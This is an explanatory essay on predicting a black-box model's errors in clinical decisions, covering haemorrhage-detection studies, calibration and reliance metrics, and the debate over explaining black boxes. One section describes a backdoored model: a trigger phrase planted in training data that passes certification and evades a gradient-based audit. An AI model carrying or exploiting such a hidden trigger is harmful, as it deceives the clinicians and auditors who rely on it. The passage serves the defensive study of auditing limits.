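# Predicting a black-box model's errors as a way to explain its outputs in high-stakes decisions

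## What it means to explain a black box by predicting its errors

Doctors and operators often have to act on the output of a machine-learning model that nobody on site can inspect. Error prediction can help them by using a separate procedure to estimate, from the model's inputs and outputs, how likely a particular output is to be wrong and in what circumstances the model fails. The person making the decision sees this estimate beside the output. Computer-vision researchers call this failure detection or selective prediction, language-model researchers call it uncertainty quantification, and roboticists call it introspection. Most explainable-AI researchers look for the reasons behind an output, whereas error prediction estimates how far a person can rely on it.

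### One scan and an average

Suppose a radiologist in an emergency department looks over a CT scan of a patient's head once and sees no bleeding. A commercial program also reports no haemorrhage. The radiologist has to decide whether to go over the scan again.

*Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) tested one such program, a commercial tool called Aidoc that gives a yes-or-no result, on 2,153 emergency head scans at Geneva University Hospitals. The study hid Aidoc's results from the doctors and compared them with the attending radiologists' final reports. Aidoc found 84% of the 331 haemorrhages (its sensitivity) and correctly returned "no" for 94.4% of the scans without one (its specificity). When it returned "no", it was right 97% of the time.

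The 97% is an average over some 1,770 "no" results, and the 53 wrong ones were not evenly spread. The study's figures imply that about 1 "no" in 20 was wrong when the doctor ordered the scan because of a suspected haemorrhage, compared with about 1 in 165 when the doctor suspected ischaemia, a blocked blood supply. Detection also varied with the type of bleeding. The program detected 97.7% of the cases that combined several types of haemorrhage, but 69.2% of bleeds at a single site, and only 2 of 8 chronic subdural haematomas, which are old collections of blood under the brain's outer membrane that look less dense on a scan.

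The radiologist can't look up the row for chronic subdurals, because they don't know whether the patient has one. They need the chance that the program's "no" on this scan is wrong, given what is visible about the image and the patient. If that chance is high, knowing what the program tends to miss also helps the radiologist decide where to look.

Even a better average would not show which scans a program is likely to get wrong. Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, pooled 51 studies and found a sensitivity of 94.5%, or 90.7% for programs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Yet the six centres that Pedrini and colleagues list for the same Aidoc software report sensitivities from 68% to 92%. A second product's accuracy varied within a single hospital. Roshan, Al-Shaikhli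 and colleagues (2024), in *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis*, found that a "no" from Viz.ai's program was right 99% of the time across 4,203 scans. In a subset that they sorted by type, the program detected 94% of bleeds within the brain tissue and 44% of bleeds in the brain's fluid-filled ventricles, though only 16 cases were of the second type. For bleeds within the tissue, it detected 99% of those above five cubic centimetres and 84% of the smaller ones.

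Ignoring the software can also lead to missed diagnoses. Geneva's radiology residents, with a sensitivity of 96.4%, were clearly better than the software, but they still missed 12 haemorrhages, 6 of which the software had marked as positive. Its output is therefore useful if radiologists can tell when to trust it, but at present they have little help with that. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that radiology accounted for about 76% of FDA-authorised AI devices at the end of 2025. It describes the commercial products as typically closed, which leaves clinicians to work out for themselves which outputs are reliable.

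### What a black box lets through

A black box is a model that people can study only through its inputs and outputs. Its workings may be commercially secret, or they may be visible but impossible for anyone to interpret. The primary model is the model whose output a person is deciding whether to use. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for haemorrhage-detection software that is monitored by a panel of other models. An error predictor is any procedure that estimates the probability that a given output of the primary model is wrong. This definition is broad enough to include a second neural network, a vote among several networks, and a simple rule such as "distrust any score near the cut-off".

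The information available to an error predictor depends on what the model's interface returns. Some interfaces return only a label, like Aidoc's yes or no in Geneva. The predictor then needs information from elsewhere, perhaps from the scan itself or from other programs that read the same scan. Many classifiers also return a score, a number that rises with the evidence for a finding. Language models produce their answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and some interfaces report the probability the model assigned to each token.

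If a model's answers vary by chance, a user can also ask the same question many times and see how much the answers differ. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which the confidence in an answer is the fraction of sampled responses that give it.

Each kind of access to a model leaves some errors undetected. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts language models' wrong answers by whether they recur in every sample and whether their tokens have high probability. Repeated sampling can expose wrong answers that change between samples, and token probabilities can expose those with low probability, but neither exposes an error that is both stable and highly probable. For these errors, Chauhan proposes using a separate model as a judge, preferably from another provider, because models with similar training data may share the same misconception.

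Papers on this subject use "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" inconsistently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as designing inputs and analysing the outputs, grey-box access as a limited view of the inner workings, and white-box access as full access to the weights and internal activations, with the ability to retrain the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, follow that scheme and class token probabilities as grey-box, while Chauhan calls them white-box. For someone who has to act on an answer, what matters in practice is the information that comes with it. Token probabilities that the interface returns are therefore part of the output, and a model that outsiders know only through them is still a black box. However, vendors have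 a reason to withhold these probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details such as the model's size, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

A language model can also produce a self-report, which is its answer to a question about its own confidence, correctness or reasons. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* includes a typical method, which is to ask the model several times for a number from 0 to 100 and average the results. A self-report is text like any other output, so whether it carries information about the answer's correctness has to be tested.

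Self-report is easy to confuse with introspection, which has two different meanings. In robotics, introspection is a separate error predictor, such as a module that uses a drone's camera images to predict when its navigation will fail. In work on language models, introspection means that a model has access to facts about itself that an outside observer lacks. A model could give accurate self-reports without introspection in this second sense if an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs could have made equally good predictions.

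### Why this output, whether it is right, and where the model fails

People who want an explanation of a model's output may want to know why the model gave that output, whether the output is right, or in what kinds of cases the model tends to fail. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) retells an example that shows the difference between knowing why a classifier chose a label and knowing where it fails. A classifier that sorted pictures of wolves from pictures of huskies turned out to label an animal a wolf if there was snow in the background. If it labels a new picture "wolf", the snow explains the label but doesn't settle whether it is right, since the animal may well be a wolf. The classifier presumably fails on huskies in snow and on wolves in summer. In this case the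 reason for the output is a good guide to where the classifier fails, which is the best argument for asking "why". But only a person who knew that snow is irrelevant could get from the reason to the failures.

The standard way to explain a black box's outputs is to build a surrogate and read it as an account of them. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short list of rules, that imitates the black box's outputs, usually near one case. Guidotti and colleagues call an explanation local if it covers a single decision and global if it covers the model's whole logic. They judge a surrogate partly by its fidelity, which is how accurately it reproduces the black box's outputs. Because fidelity is measured against those outputs and not the correct answers, a perfectly faithful surrogate of the Geneva program would also return "no" for the 53 haemorrhages the program missed.

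Medical image software more often explains its output with a heatmap that colours the regions that contributed most to it. Vendors and guidelines offer heatmaps as a safeguard, assuming that a doctor will notice when the model has used the wrong part of the picture. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether plausible heatmaps go with right answers. They trained two classifiers on chest X-rays from one US hospital, tried them at Stanford and in Hanoi, and measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the positive findings from one of the classifiers were false. Keeping only the half with the highest scores reduced that to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred heatmaps reduced it to 50.3%. At the original hospital, selecting by heatmap gave a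 slightly higher share of false positives than keeping every positive finding. Adding the heatmap measure to the model's own confidence produced no useful gain at any site.

This is fairly strong evidence against one specific hope but weaker evidence about heatmaps in general, because how much a heatmap concentrates on the chest is a crude measure of what a radiologist might notice in it.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests which detect failures can't explain where the failures come from or suggest a principled repair, and that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features. This is a real limit of error prediction, since an estimated 30% chance of error doesn't show a developer what to fix. But the paper also proposes judging explanations by the decisions they make possible. By that standard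 an error estimate has a reasonable claim to be an explanation, because it helps the radiologist decide whether to look again.

### A worked example: 1,000 cases

Suppose the primary model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and an error predictor flags 70% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. It then flags 70 wrong outputs and 90 right ones. The table compares this with a second setting, where the predictor is the same but the model errs in only 20 cases.

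| | Model wrong in 100 of 1,000 | Model wrong in 20 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs with a flag | 70 | 14 |
| Right outputs with a flag | 90 | 98 |
| Flags in total | 160 | 112 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 44% | 12.5% |
| Errors among unflagged cases | 30 of 840 (3.6%) | 6 of 888 (0.7%) |

The predictor is useful in the left-hand column. A radiologist who rereads all 160 flagged cases finds a real error in about every second or third one, while 160 cases picked at random would contain about 16 errors. The unflagged cases have an error rate of 3.6%, compared with 10% for the full set, but they still include 30 errors that come with no warning. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) calls such errors silent failures.

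In the right-hand column, the radiologist has to reread eight flagged scans for each real error. The predictor still wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs, but there are now far more correct outputs. The better the primary model, the larger the share of warnings that are false alarms. Haemorrhage software is nearer to this column than to the other, since 3% of the "no" results in Geneva were wrong. Whether eight rereadings per error is too many depends on how much effort a reread takes and how much harm a missed error does, and an error predictor's score doesn't measure either.

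### How researchers score error predictors

Discrimination is how well a predictor ranks wrong outputs above right ones. Researchers usually report it as the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher predicted chance of error than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The flagging rule in the example has an AUROC of 0.80 in both columns, because the calculation uses only the 70% and the 10%. So readers can't tell from a published AUROC alone whether 44% or 12.5% of the flags will be real errors. Chapagai and colleagues' results give a sense of realistic values. For positive findings at the original hospital, the distance between the model's score and its cut-off had an AUROC of 0.65 or 0.66, while the heatmap measure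 had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.52.

A haemorrhage program and its error predictor each have an AUROC. The program's AUROC describes how well it separates bleeds from healthy scans, and the error predictor's describes how well it separates the program's mistakes from its successes. A program can have a very high AUROC while its mistakes remain hard to spot.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among outputs with a stated 20% chance of error, 20% should turn out wrong. Researchers often summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort cases into bins by stated probability, take the gap between the stated and observed rates in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses 15 bins and treats calibration as separate from ranking.

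In principle, calibration and ranking are independent. A predictor that assigns every case the average error rate has a calibration error of zero, as *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) points out, but it can't distinguish errors from correct outputs. It would show the radiologist "3% chance of error" beside every "no", which would be right on average but wouldn't help with any particular scan. Conversely, halving all of a calibrated predictor's probabilities ruins its calibration but doesn't change its ranking.

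Calibration can also change between settings even when ranking does not. If the predictor in the example labels flagged cases "44% chance of error" and unflagged ones "3.6%", both labels are accurate at the first hospital. At the second, the true error rates are 12.5% and 0.7%, so the labels overstate the risk three to six times over, although the AUROC is the same. This is a mild form of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was built on and the cases it is now used on.

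Cut-offs can fail in a similar way. Chapagai and colleagues set their classifiers' cut-offs at the original hospital, where one classifier detected 42.4% of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs). At Stanford, with the same cut-off, it detected 0.8%, even though it still ranked oedema cases well above the others. This failure was in the primary model, but an error predictor with a fixed warning threshold could fail in the same way.

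A false alarm is a warning on an output that was right. The false-alarm rate can be calculated with at least three denominators. In the left-hand column of the table, the 90 false alarms are 10% of right outputs, 56% of warnings and 9% of all cases. A vendor could truthfully quote any of these rates, but the person who receives the warnings will mostly notice that 56% of them are false.

The last common measure compares the error rate with coverage, the share of cases kept. It suits deferral, a rule that uses the model's output in some cases and hands the others to a person. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) applies it to cervical screening by keeping the most confident predictions, deferring the rest, and counting the errors among those kept. In the worked example, using only the unflagged outputs gives 84% coverage at an error rate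 of 3.6%. Repeating the calculation for every possible coverage gives a curve, on which a hospital can find the point that matches the number of cases its staff can handle.

To compress the curve into one number, researchers take the area under it, the AURC. In the version that *ShiftGuard* uses, one orders the N cases from lowest to highest predicted chance of error, computes the error rate R among the first case, the first two, and so on up to all N, and averages:

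AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

A lower score is better. With four cases and one error, a predictor that ranks the error last scores (0 + 0 + 0 + ¼)/4, or about 0.06, while one that ranks it first scores (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼)/4, or about 0.52.

Jaeger and colleagues prefer the AURC to the AUROC because it also reflects how often the primary model is wrong. They worry about methods that alter the model to make its errors easier to detect. If the alteration also adds a batch of obvious new errors, the AUROC goes up while the system gets worse. A hospital with closed software can't alter the model, so it avoids this problem, but it faces a related one when comparing products. Two products make different errors, some easier to catch than others, so the AUROCs of their error predictions are weak evidence of which product is safer to use.

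Jaeger and colleagues also object to the common practice of testing whether a method can spot unusual inputs instead of whether it can predict errors. They give the example of a classifier trained to tell apes from bears. It may well correctly label a breed of ape that was absent from its training data, in which case a warning would be a false alarm. It can't correctly label a house number, because neither answer is right. It can also mislabel an ordinary picture of a bear. A detector of unusual inputs may be useful, but its score doesn't measure its ability to find errors.

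### How researchers score the person's decision

All of these measures assess only the estimate. A person then decides whether to follow the model's advice, and the simplest way to score those decisions is to sort them into four outcomes, by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. Following right advice and overriding wrong advice are both appropriate reliance. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and overriding right advice is underreliance. Overreliance often goes with automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself.

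*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that a person's final answer can match the program's even when the program had no influence. A radiologist who independently misses a bleed and then sees the program's mistaken "no" is counted as overreliant, even though the program didn't change the answer. Likewise, if the radiologist and the program independently reach the same correct reading, this counts as appropriate reliance. To separate influence from coincidence, 20 of the 22 experiments used, at least in part, a two-step design in which participants commit to an answer, see the advice, and may then revise.

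Once a person's first answer is recorded, researchers can count only the cases where advice could have made a difference. Raees and Papangelis describe two ratios for this, introduced by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong. An intervention that merely makes people more compliant raises the first ratio and lowers the second, so reporting both reveals the tradeoff. This two-step design loses some realism because it requires an answer before the advice is shown, whereas a radiologist at work may see the software's result before forming any opinion.

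Many studies report a simpler measure, such as how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with 100 wrong outputs, if each decision is yes or no, a doctor who overrides only the 100 wrong outputs gets every case right. Another doctor overrides 100 right outputs and follows all the wrong ones, and so gets 800 cases right. Both agree with the model 90% of the time. A third doctor always follows the model, so she agrees with it 100% of the time and gets 900 cases right. Ranking the doctors by agreement puts the third first and the other two level.

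Self-rated trust has a different weakness, which is that it measures an attitude rather than behaviour. Raees and Papangelis note that people may trust a system because it tends to share their opinion, and may have to use a system they distrust. A single rating also can't show whether someone tells good advice from bad case by case. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't estimate how closely trust ratings track behaviour. Such ratings may still be useful as a record of how people feel about a tool, but the argument gives reason to doubt any claim that a warning system works because its users report more trust, or less.

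Final accuracy is a better guide, and 16 of the 22 experiments report it, but it should be compared with the accuracy a person achieves when checking the model without the predictor. Suppose a careful radiologist without an error predictor catches 80 of the model's 100 errors. With the predictor from the worked example, the radiologist rereads the 160 flagged cases, catches all 70 errors among them, and accepts the other 840 outputs without a second look. The predictor has worked as specified and the radiologist's workload has fallen, but 30 errors now get through instead of 20.

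## Theory: whether predicted errors explain, and what outputs alone can show

A radiologist who learns that a program's "no" has a 5% chance of being wrong still doesn't know why the program returned it. Whether such an estimate can serve as an explanation depends partly on an older dispute about whether people should explain black boxes at all.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with interpretable models, which are simple enough in form for a person to follow. Rudin mainly criticizes surrogate explanations.

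Rudin's central premise is that a surrogate "must be wrong" on some inputs. If it matched the black box on every input, the user could keep the surrogate and discard the black box. So a surrogate that can't replace the black box must differ from it in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. Her example is a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. A tenth of its explanations are then wrong, and she concludes that the user can trust neither the explanations nor the black box. That error rate alone doesn't justify her conclusion, since doctors rely on many tests that are wrong a tenth of the time. But they usually know what a wrong test result would mean, which is less clear for a wrong explanation.

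Rudin also argues that a surrogate can match the outputs and still misdescribe how the model produces them. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The explanation "high risk because he is black" could then fit the scores but misstate how COMPAS calculated them. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

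Another premise is that the decision-maker knows things the model doesn't. COMPAS scores don't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge has to combine the score with that seriousness somehow. When the model is a black box, the judge has no guide to how much to adjust the score, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know they need to adjust it. An explanation also adds a second model that can go wrong and needs troubleshooting.

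The argument also assumes that giving up the black box sacrifices little accuracy. Rudin's evidence for this comes mostly from structured data, meaning tables of meaningful quantities. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. A three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy. Her case is therefore strong for risk scores but weaker for head scans. In both cases she is addressing whoever chooses the model, who is usually not the radiologist on duty.

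### Reliability in place of reasons

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that explanations fitted after the fact only approximate the model, but deny that this makes the explanations useless. Human experts also give reasons that don't match the process behind their judgements, and scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. They divide the black box problem into several problems that need different remedies. Two of these, taken from the philosopher Krishnan, matter most here. The justification problem is whether a clinician may accept an output without understanding the reasoning behind it. The reconciliation problem is how a clinician can rationally settle a disagreement with the model.

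One answer to the justification problem that Hatherley and colleagues cite is information about reliability. Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend this answer, which they call computational reliabilism, in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*. They hold that a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's output because the algorithm is reliable, and that evidence of this can come from outside the algorithm. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the position from computer simulations to machine learning in general.

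Durán and Jongsma also argue that the demand for transparency recreates the problem it is meant to solve. If a second algorithm displays the workings of the first as a heatmap or a decision tree, the doctor needs a reason to believe that the display is accurate, but the second algorithm is as opaque to the doctor as the first. Explaining the second with a third raises the same problem again. This is a good argument against surrogates, but it has less force against Rudin's own proposal, because the user of a three-rule model doesn't have to trust a second algorithm to explain it.

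In Durán and Jongsma's reliabilist account, reliability can justify a belief but isn't enough to justify an action. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, give the example of a clinician who has good grounds for believing that a patient has cancer but needs further reasons, some of them moral, before giving chemotherapy.

Véliz and colleagues also object that an algorithm can be reliable in one place and time but not in another. They imagine a diagnostic model that has learned to associate living near a toxic factory with severe cancer. After the factory closes, the extra risk eventually disappears, but the model continues to overdiagnose patients who live nearby. An error predictor could in principle catch this because it assesses individual cases rather than overall reliability. But it would need recent cases with known answers, which are hard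 to get here. If a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have caused harm, the patient's later history won't show that the operation was unnecessary. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment.

### What an error forecast claims

The first two of Rudin's objections largely don't apply to an error forecast, because it predicts how often outputs like this one are wrong and makes no claim about how the model works. Anyone with the correct answers can check that rate. ProPublica's alleged mistake isn't possible here, because "the model is wrong more often for this group" implies nothing about which features the model uses.

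A version of the "must be wrong" argument also applies to error prediction. If the output is a yes or a no, anyone who knew exactly which outputs were wrong could reverse them and have a perfect classifier. On a hard task, therefore, error predictors will miss some errors and raise some false alarms. But a forecast can include its own uncertainty, so a stated 30% chance of error is consistent with the output being right.

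Rudin's point about outside knowledge still holds almost entirely, and it is also the reconciliation problem. Suppose the program returns "no", the error predictor gives that "no" a 5% chance of being wrong, and the radiologist notices a faint bright patch. Suppose also that radiologists notice such a patch in 90% of cases where this kind of "no" is wrong and 10% of cases where it is right. Out of 1,000 such results, the patch would appear in 45 of the 50 that are wrong and 95 of the 950 that are right. The chance that this "no" is wrong is therefore 45 in 140, or 32%. But if the error predictor had already used the patch to arrive at its 5%, the right figure would still be 5%. The radiologist can't tell from the forecast alone whether the predictor used the patch.

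A faithful account of the program's reasons might settle the question, for instance by showing that the program had detected the patch and classified it as calcium. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, found that clinicians wanted to know why a program had flagged a patient as high-risk so they could decide whether and how to act. A description of where the program fails would be a partial substitute. A radiologist who knows that the program tends to miss faint, old bleeds can recognize that the patch falls within that weakness.

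### Two models that pass the same tests

An error predictor learns from a record of inputs, outputs and correct answers, so it can't detect a fault that doesn't affect that record. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) turn this into what they call a separation theorem.

Let X be an input, Y the correct answer and f(X) the model's output. A prediction-side certificate is any quantity that depends only on the joint distribution of X, Y and f(X) in the data used to certify the model. Accuracy and calibration are examples, and an error predictor trained only on those data has the same limits. The theorem states that there are pairs of models, one sound and one compromised, with these properties:

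- Every prediction-side certificate is identical for the two models.
- The compromised model's sensitivity to its inputs differs from the sound model's by as much as one likes, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- After deployment, on a different mix of cases, the compromised model is less accurate by any chosen margin below 50 percentage points.

The proof adds an input v that equals zero in every certification case. The sound model gives v a weight of zero and the compromised model gives it a large weight W, but because v is zero, both models return the same scores during certification. After deployment, some cases have v = 1, which shifts the compromised model's score by W and flips its answers. In a demonstration with a small simulated dataset and W = 8, the two models made identical predictions on the certification data, but after deployment the sound model was 82% accurate and the compromised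 model 41%. In practice, v might be a trigger planted by an attacker or a sensor signal that appears only under unusual conditions.

A second theorem covers an input that is almost always near zero. The certificates then differ by a small amount that vanishes as the input approaches zero. As Shakhovska and colleagues make clear, both theorems prove only that such models can exist, not how common they are.

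Labelled cases from the hospital's own use of the model help an outside error predictor, because the theorem covers only what one can know before conditions change. If the hospital in the demonstration checked 20 recent outputs, it would expect about 16 to be right with the sound model and 8 with the compromised one. A rare trigger is much harder to find. If it occurs in one case in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 labelled cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. More labelled cases from the certification data don't help, because the theorem already assumes that the labels are available, and every extra case still has v = 0.

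Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting such faults before deployment requires access to the model's structure, so buyers of closed products would need arrangements such as audits at the vendor. This goes further than the proof, because the theorem covers only outputs on sampled cases, and black-box access normally also lets a tester design inputs. Anyone who set v to 1 in the demonstration would see the score change without opening the model. If the interface returns a score, a tester can even estimate the sensitivity that the theorem treats as structural by changing one input at a time. The practical obstacle is the size of the search, since a tester can try a dozen inputs one by one but not every possible phrase or pattern of pixels.

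Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee that an audit will find a planted flaw either. Shakhovska and colleagues added a trigger phrase to some of the training texts for a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the phrase in 20% of one class of texts, the model misclassified 99% of the inputs that contained it, while its results on clean data barely changed. An audit that used the model's internal gradients also missed the trigger, because the auditors ran it on clean inputs. In a simpler linear classifier, whose weights can be read directly, the explanation-based measure did track a similar attack. Accuracy on validation data rose from 73% to 89% as that attack got stronger, so a buyer who watched only accuracy would have thought the model was improving.

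### What an outside predictor can add

Most errors aren't hidden behind a trigger. For models that output a probability, *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise account of how much an outsider with labelled cases can learn about these ordinary errors beyond what the model's reported confidence already shows.

Suppose the model gives a probability p that a scan shows a bleed, and its loss is the squared error (Y − p)², where Y is 1 for a bleed and 0 otherwise. If p is accurate, the expected loss is p(1 − p), which anyone can calculate from p alone. Gollakota and colleagues use this self-estimate as the baseline that an outside predictor has to beat. If the true probability for some group of patients is p*, the expected loss in that group is:

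p(1 − p) + (p* − p)(1 − 2p)

An outside predictor can add only the second term. If the model gives p = 0.1 for a group of patients on blood thinners whose true rate is 0.3, the self-estimate is 0.09, but the expected loss is 0.25. An outside predictor that sees the medication list can learn this difference, which the model's confidence doesn't reveal. The second term is zero if the model is calibrated for the group. It is also zero at p = 0.5, where the squared error is 0.25 whatever the answer.

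Gollakota and colleagues prove in general that an outside predictor can do substantially better than the model's self-estimate only if the model is miscalibrated for some group that the predictor can pick out. They also prove that a large enough miscalibration of this kind makes such a predictor possible. A model is called multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group in some collection, and not only on average. In their experiments, outside predictors improved more on the self-estimate when the models were further from multicalibration.

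A hospital whose error predictor beats the model's own confidence has therefore also found a way to correct that confidence, and correcting it might be better than keeping a separate error predictor. But the hospital often can't change a closed model, and it may have information the developer never had, such as the patient's history or a doctor's observations. A model can be calibrated for every group its developer could define and still be miscalibrated for groups that only the hospital can identify. Error prediction is even more useful to the hospital when the model returns only a yes or a no, because the hospital then can't see the model's confidence.

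*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to models that withhold their least certain answers. In its account, the better such a model can predict its own mistakes, the closer it comes to a model that ranks its errors perfectly.

### From one setting to another

An AI system's record at one hospital may be of little use for predicting its behaviour at another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far a system's behaviour in one setting determines its behaviour in another. They assume that the system acts on an internal model of causes and effects, that this model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the original setting, and that the system picks the decision with the best expected result.

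In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure is at one of two levels. An observer sees how often each treatment works at each level. The AI then moves to patients who take a second drug that fixes everyone's blood pressure at the level that 40% of the original patients had. The observer has never seen how the other 60% would respond at that level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit all the observations equally well. Under one, the second treatment works for 80% of the new patients and the first for 20%. Under the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

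In this example, the record does narrow the range of the AI's possible estimates of the second treatment's advantage, from between −100 and +100 percentage points to between −40 and +80. Observing the AI in more settings can narrow the range further, sometimes enough to rule out a decision. But Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour rules out no decision if observers know only that something about the setting has changed, and not how.

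These results apply most directly to systems that choose actions. A hospital that installs a haemorrhage program can run it on local scans and see what it returns, but doesn't know how often those outputs are right. The results therefore apply only partly to the hospital, but like the separation theorem, they suggest that a few hundred labelled cases from the place of use can reveal faults that a much larger record from elsewhere can't.

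### When a good forecast improves a decision

Suppose now that the forecast is as good as the data allow. In the earlier example, the error predictor flags 160 of 1,000 cases, and the model is right in 90 of those and in 810 of the other 840. If a person takes over the flagged cases and is right in a share h of them, the team's accuracy is:

(810 + 160h) / 1,000

At h = 75% the team reaches 93% accuracy, compared with 90% for the model alone. At h = 50% it falls to 89%. The team matches the model at h = 56%, the model's own accuracy on the flagged cases. Even if the person gets every flagged case right, the team can't exceed 97%, because 30 errors are not flagged.

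The same calculation for the second setting, where the model errs in only 20 cases, gives a less encouraging result.

| | Model wrong in 100 of 1,000 | Model wrong in 20 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90% | 98% |
| Person right in 75% of flagged cases | 93% | 96.6% |
| Person right in 50% of flagged cases | 89% | 93.8% |
| Accuracy the person needs to break even | 56% | 87.5% |

The person who improved the first team makes the second one worse, even though the error predictor is equally good. As models get better, handing flagged cases to a person helps only if that person is very good at those particular cases. Deferral systems such as Google DeepMind's CoDoC therefore try to learn from stored cases whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right.

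A person's average accuracy is a poor guide to h, because cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. In the Geneva data, the residents missed 6 of the 278 haemorrhages that the software found (2%) and 6 of the 53 that it missed (11%). The second rate is about five times the first, though it is still low and the counts are small.

The calculation also assumes that someone acts on the flags. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that researchers should evaluate a prediction tool by what it changes in an organisation, not only by its accuracy. In one randomised pilot they describe, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended training programmes for jobseekers. They also discuss the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An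 outside evaluation found that it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Staff who receive that many alerts may stop responding to them, including the correct ones.

### Calibrated and still misleading

People who pay attention to a forecast can still be misled by it, even if it is perfectly calibrated. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, show how this happens when the person knows something that the model doesn't. Their results concern the model's confidence in a yes-or-no answer, but they apply equally to error forecasts, since a "yes" with 60% confidence has a 40% chance of being wrong.

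In this example, a program shows either a 40% or a 60% chance of a bleed for each of 400 patients, and the doctor has also formed a view. The table shows how many patients in each group of 100 have a bleed.

| | Program shows 40% | Program shows 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor suspects a bleed | 70 | 40 |
| Doctor doesn't suspect a bleed | 10 | 80 |

The program is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients in the first column have a bleed and 120 of the 200 in the second. The doctor's suspicion is informative too, because 110 of the 200 patients she suspects of having a bleed do have one, compared with 90 of the other 200. Yet in the top right cell, where the doctor and the program both point to a bleed, only 40% of patients have one. That could happen if both tend to react to the same bright patches, many of which are harmless calcium. In the top left, her suspicion may come from the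 patient's history, which the program doesn't have.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the doctor should treat whenever a bleed is more likely than not. That means treating only the top-left and bottom-right groups, which gives the right decision for 300 of the 400 patients. But a doctor who suspects a bleed would then have to treat when the program shows 40% and hold back when it shows 60%, which hardly anyone would think of doing. A sensible person follows what Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a monotone rule, under which more confidence that there is a bleed, whether the doctor's or the program's, never turns a decision to treat into a decision not to. The best monotone rule here is to treat unless the doctor's and the program's confidence are both low, and it is right for 280 patients.

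Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations like this, where the confidence is perfectly calibrated and every monotone rule falls short. This can happen even if the program shows the exact probability of a bleed given everything in its own data.

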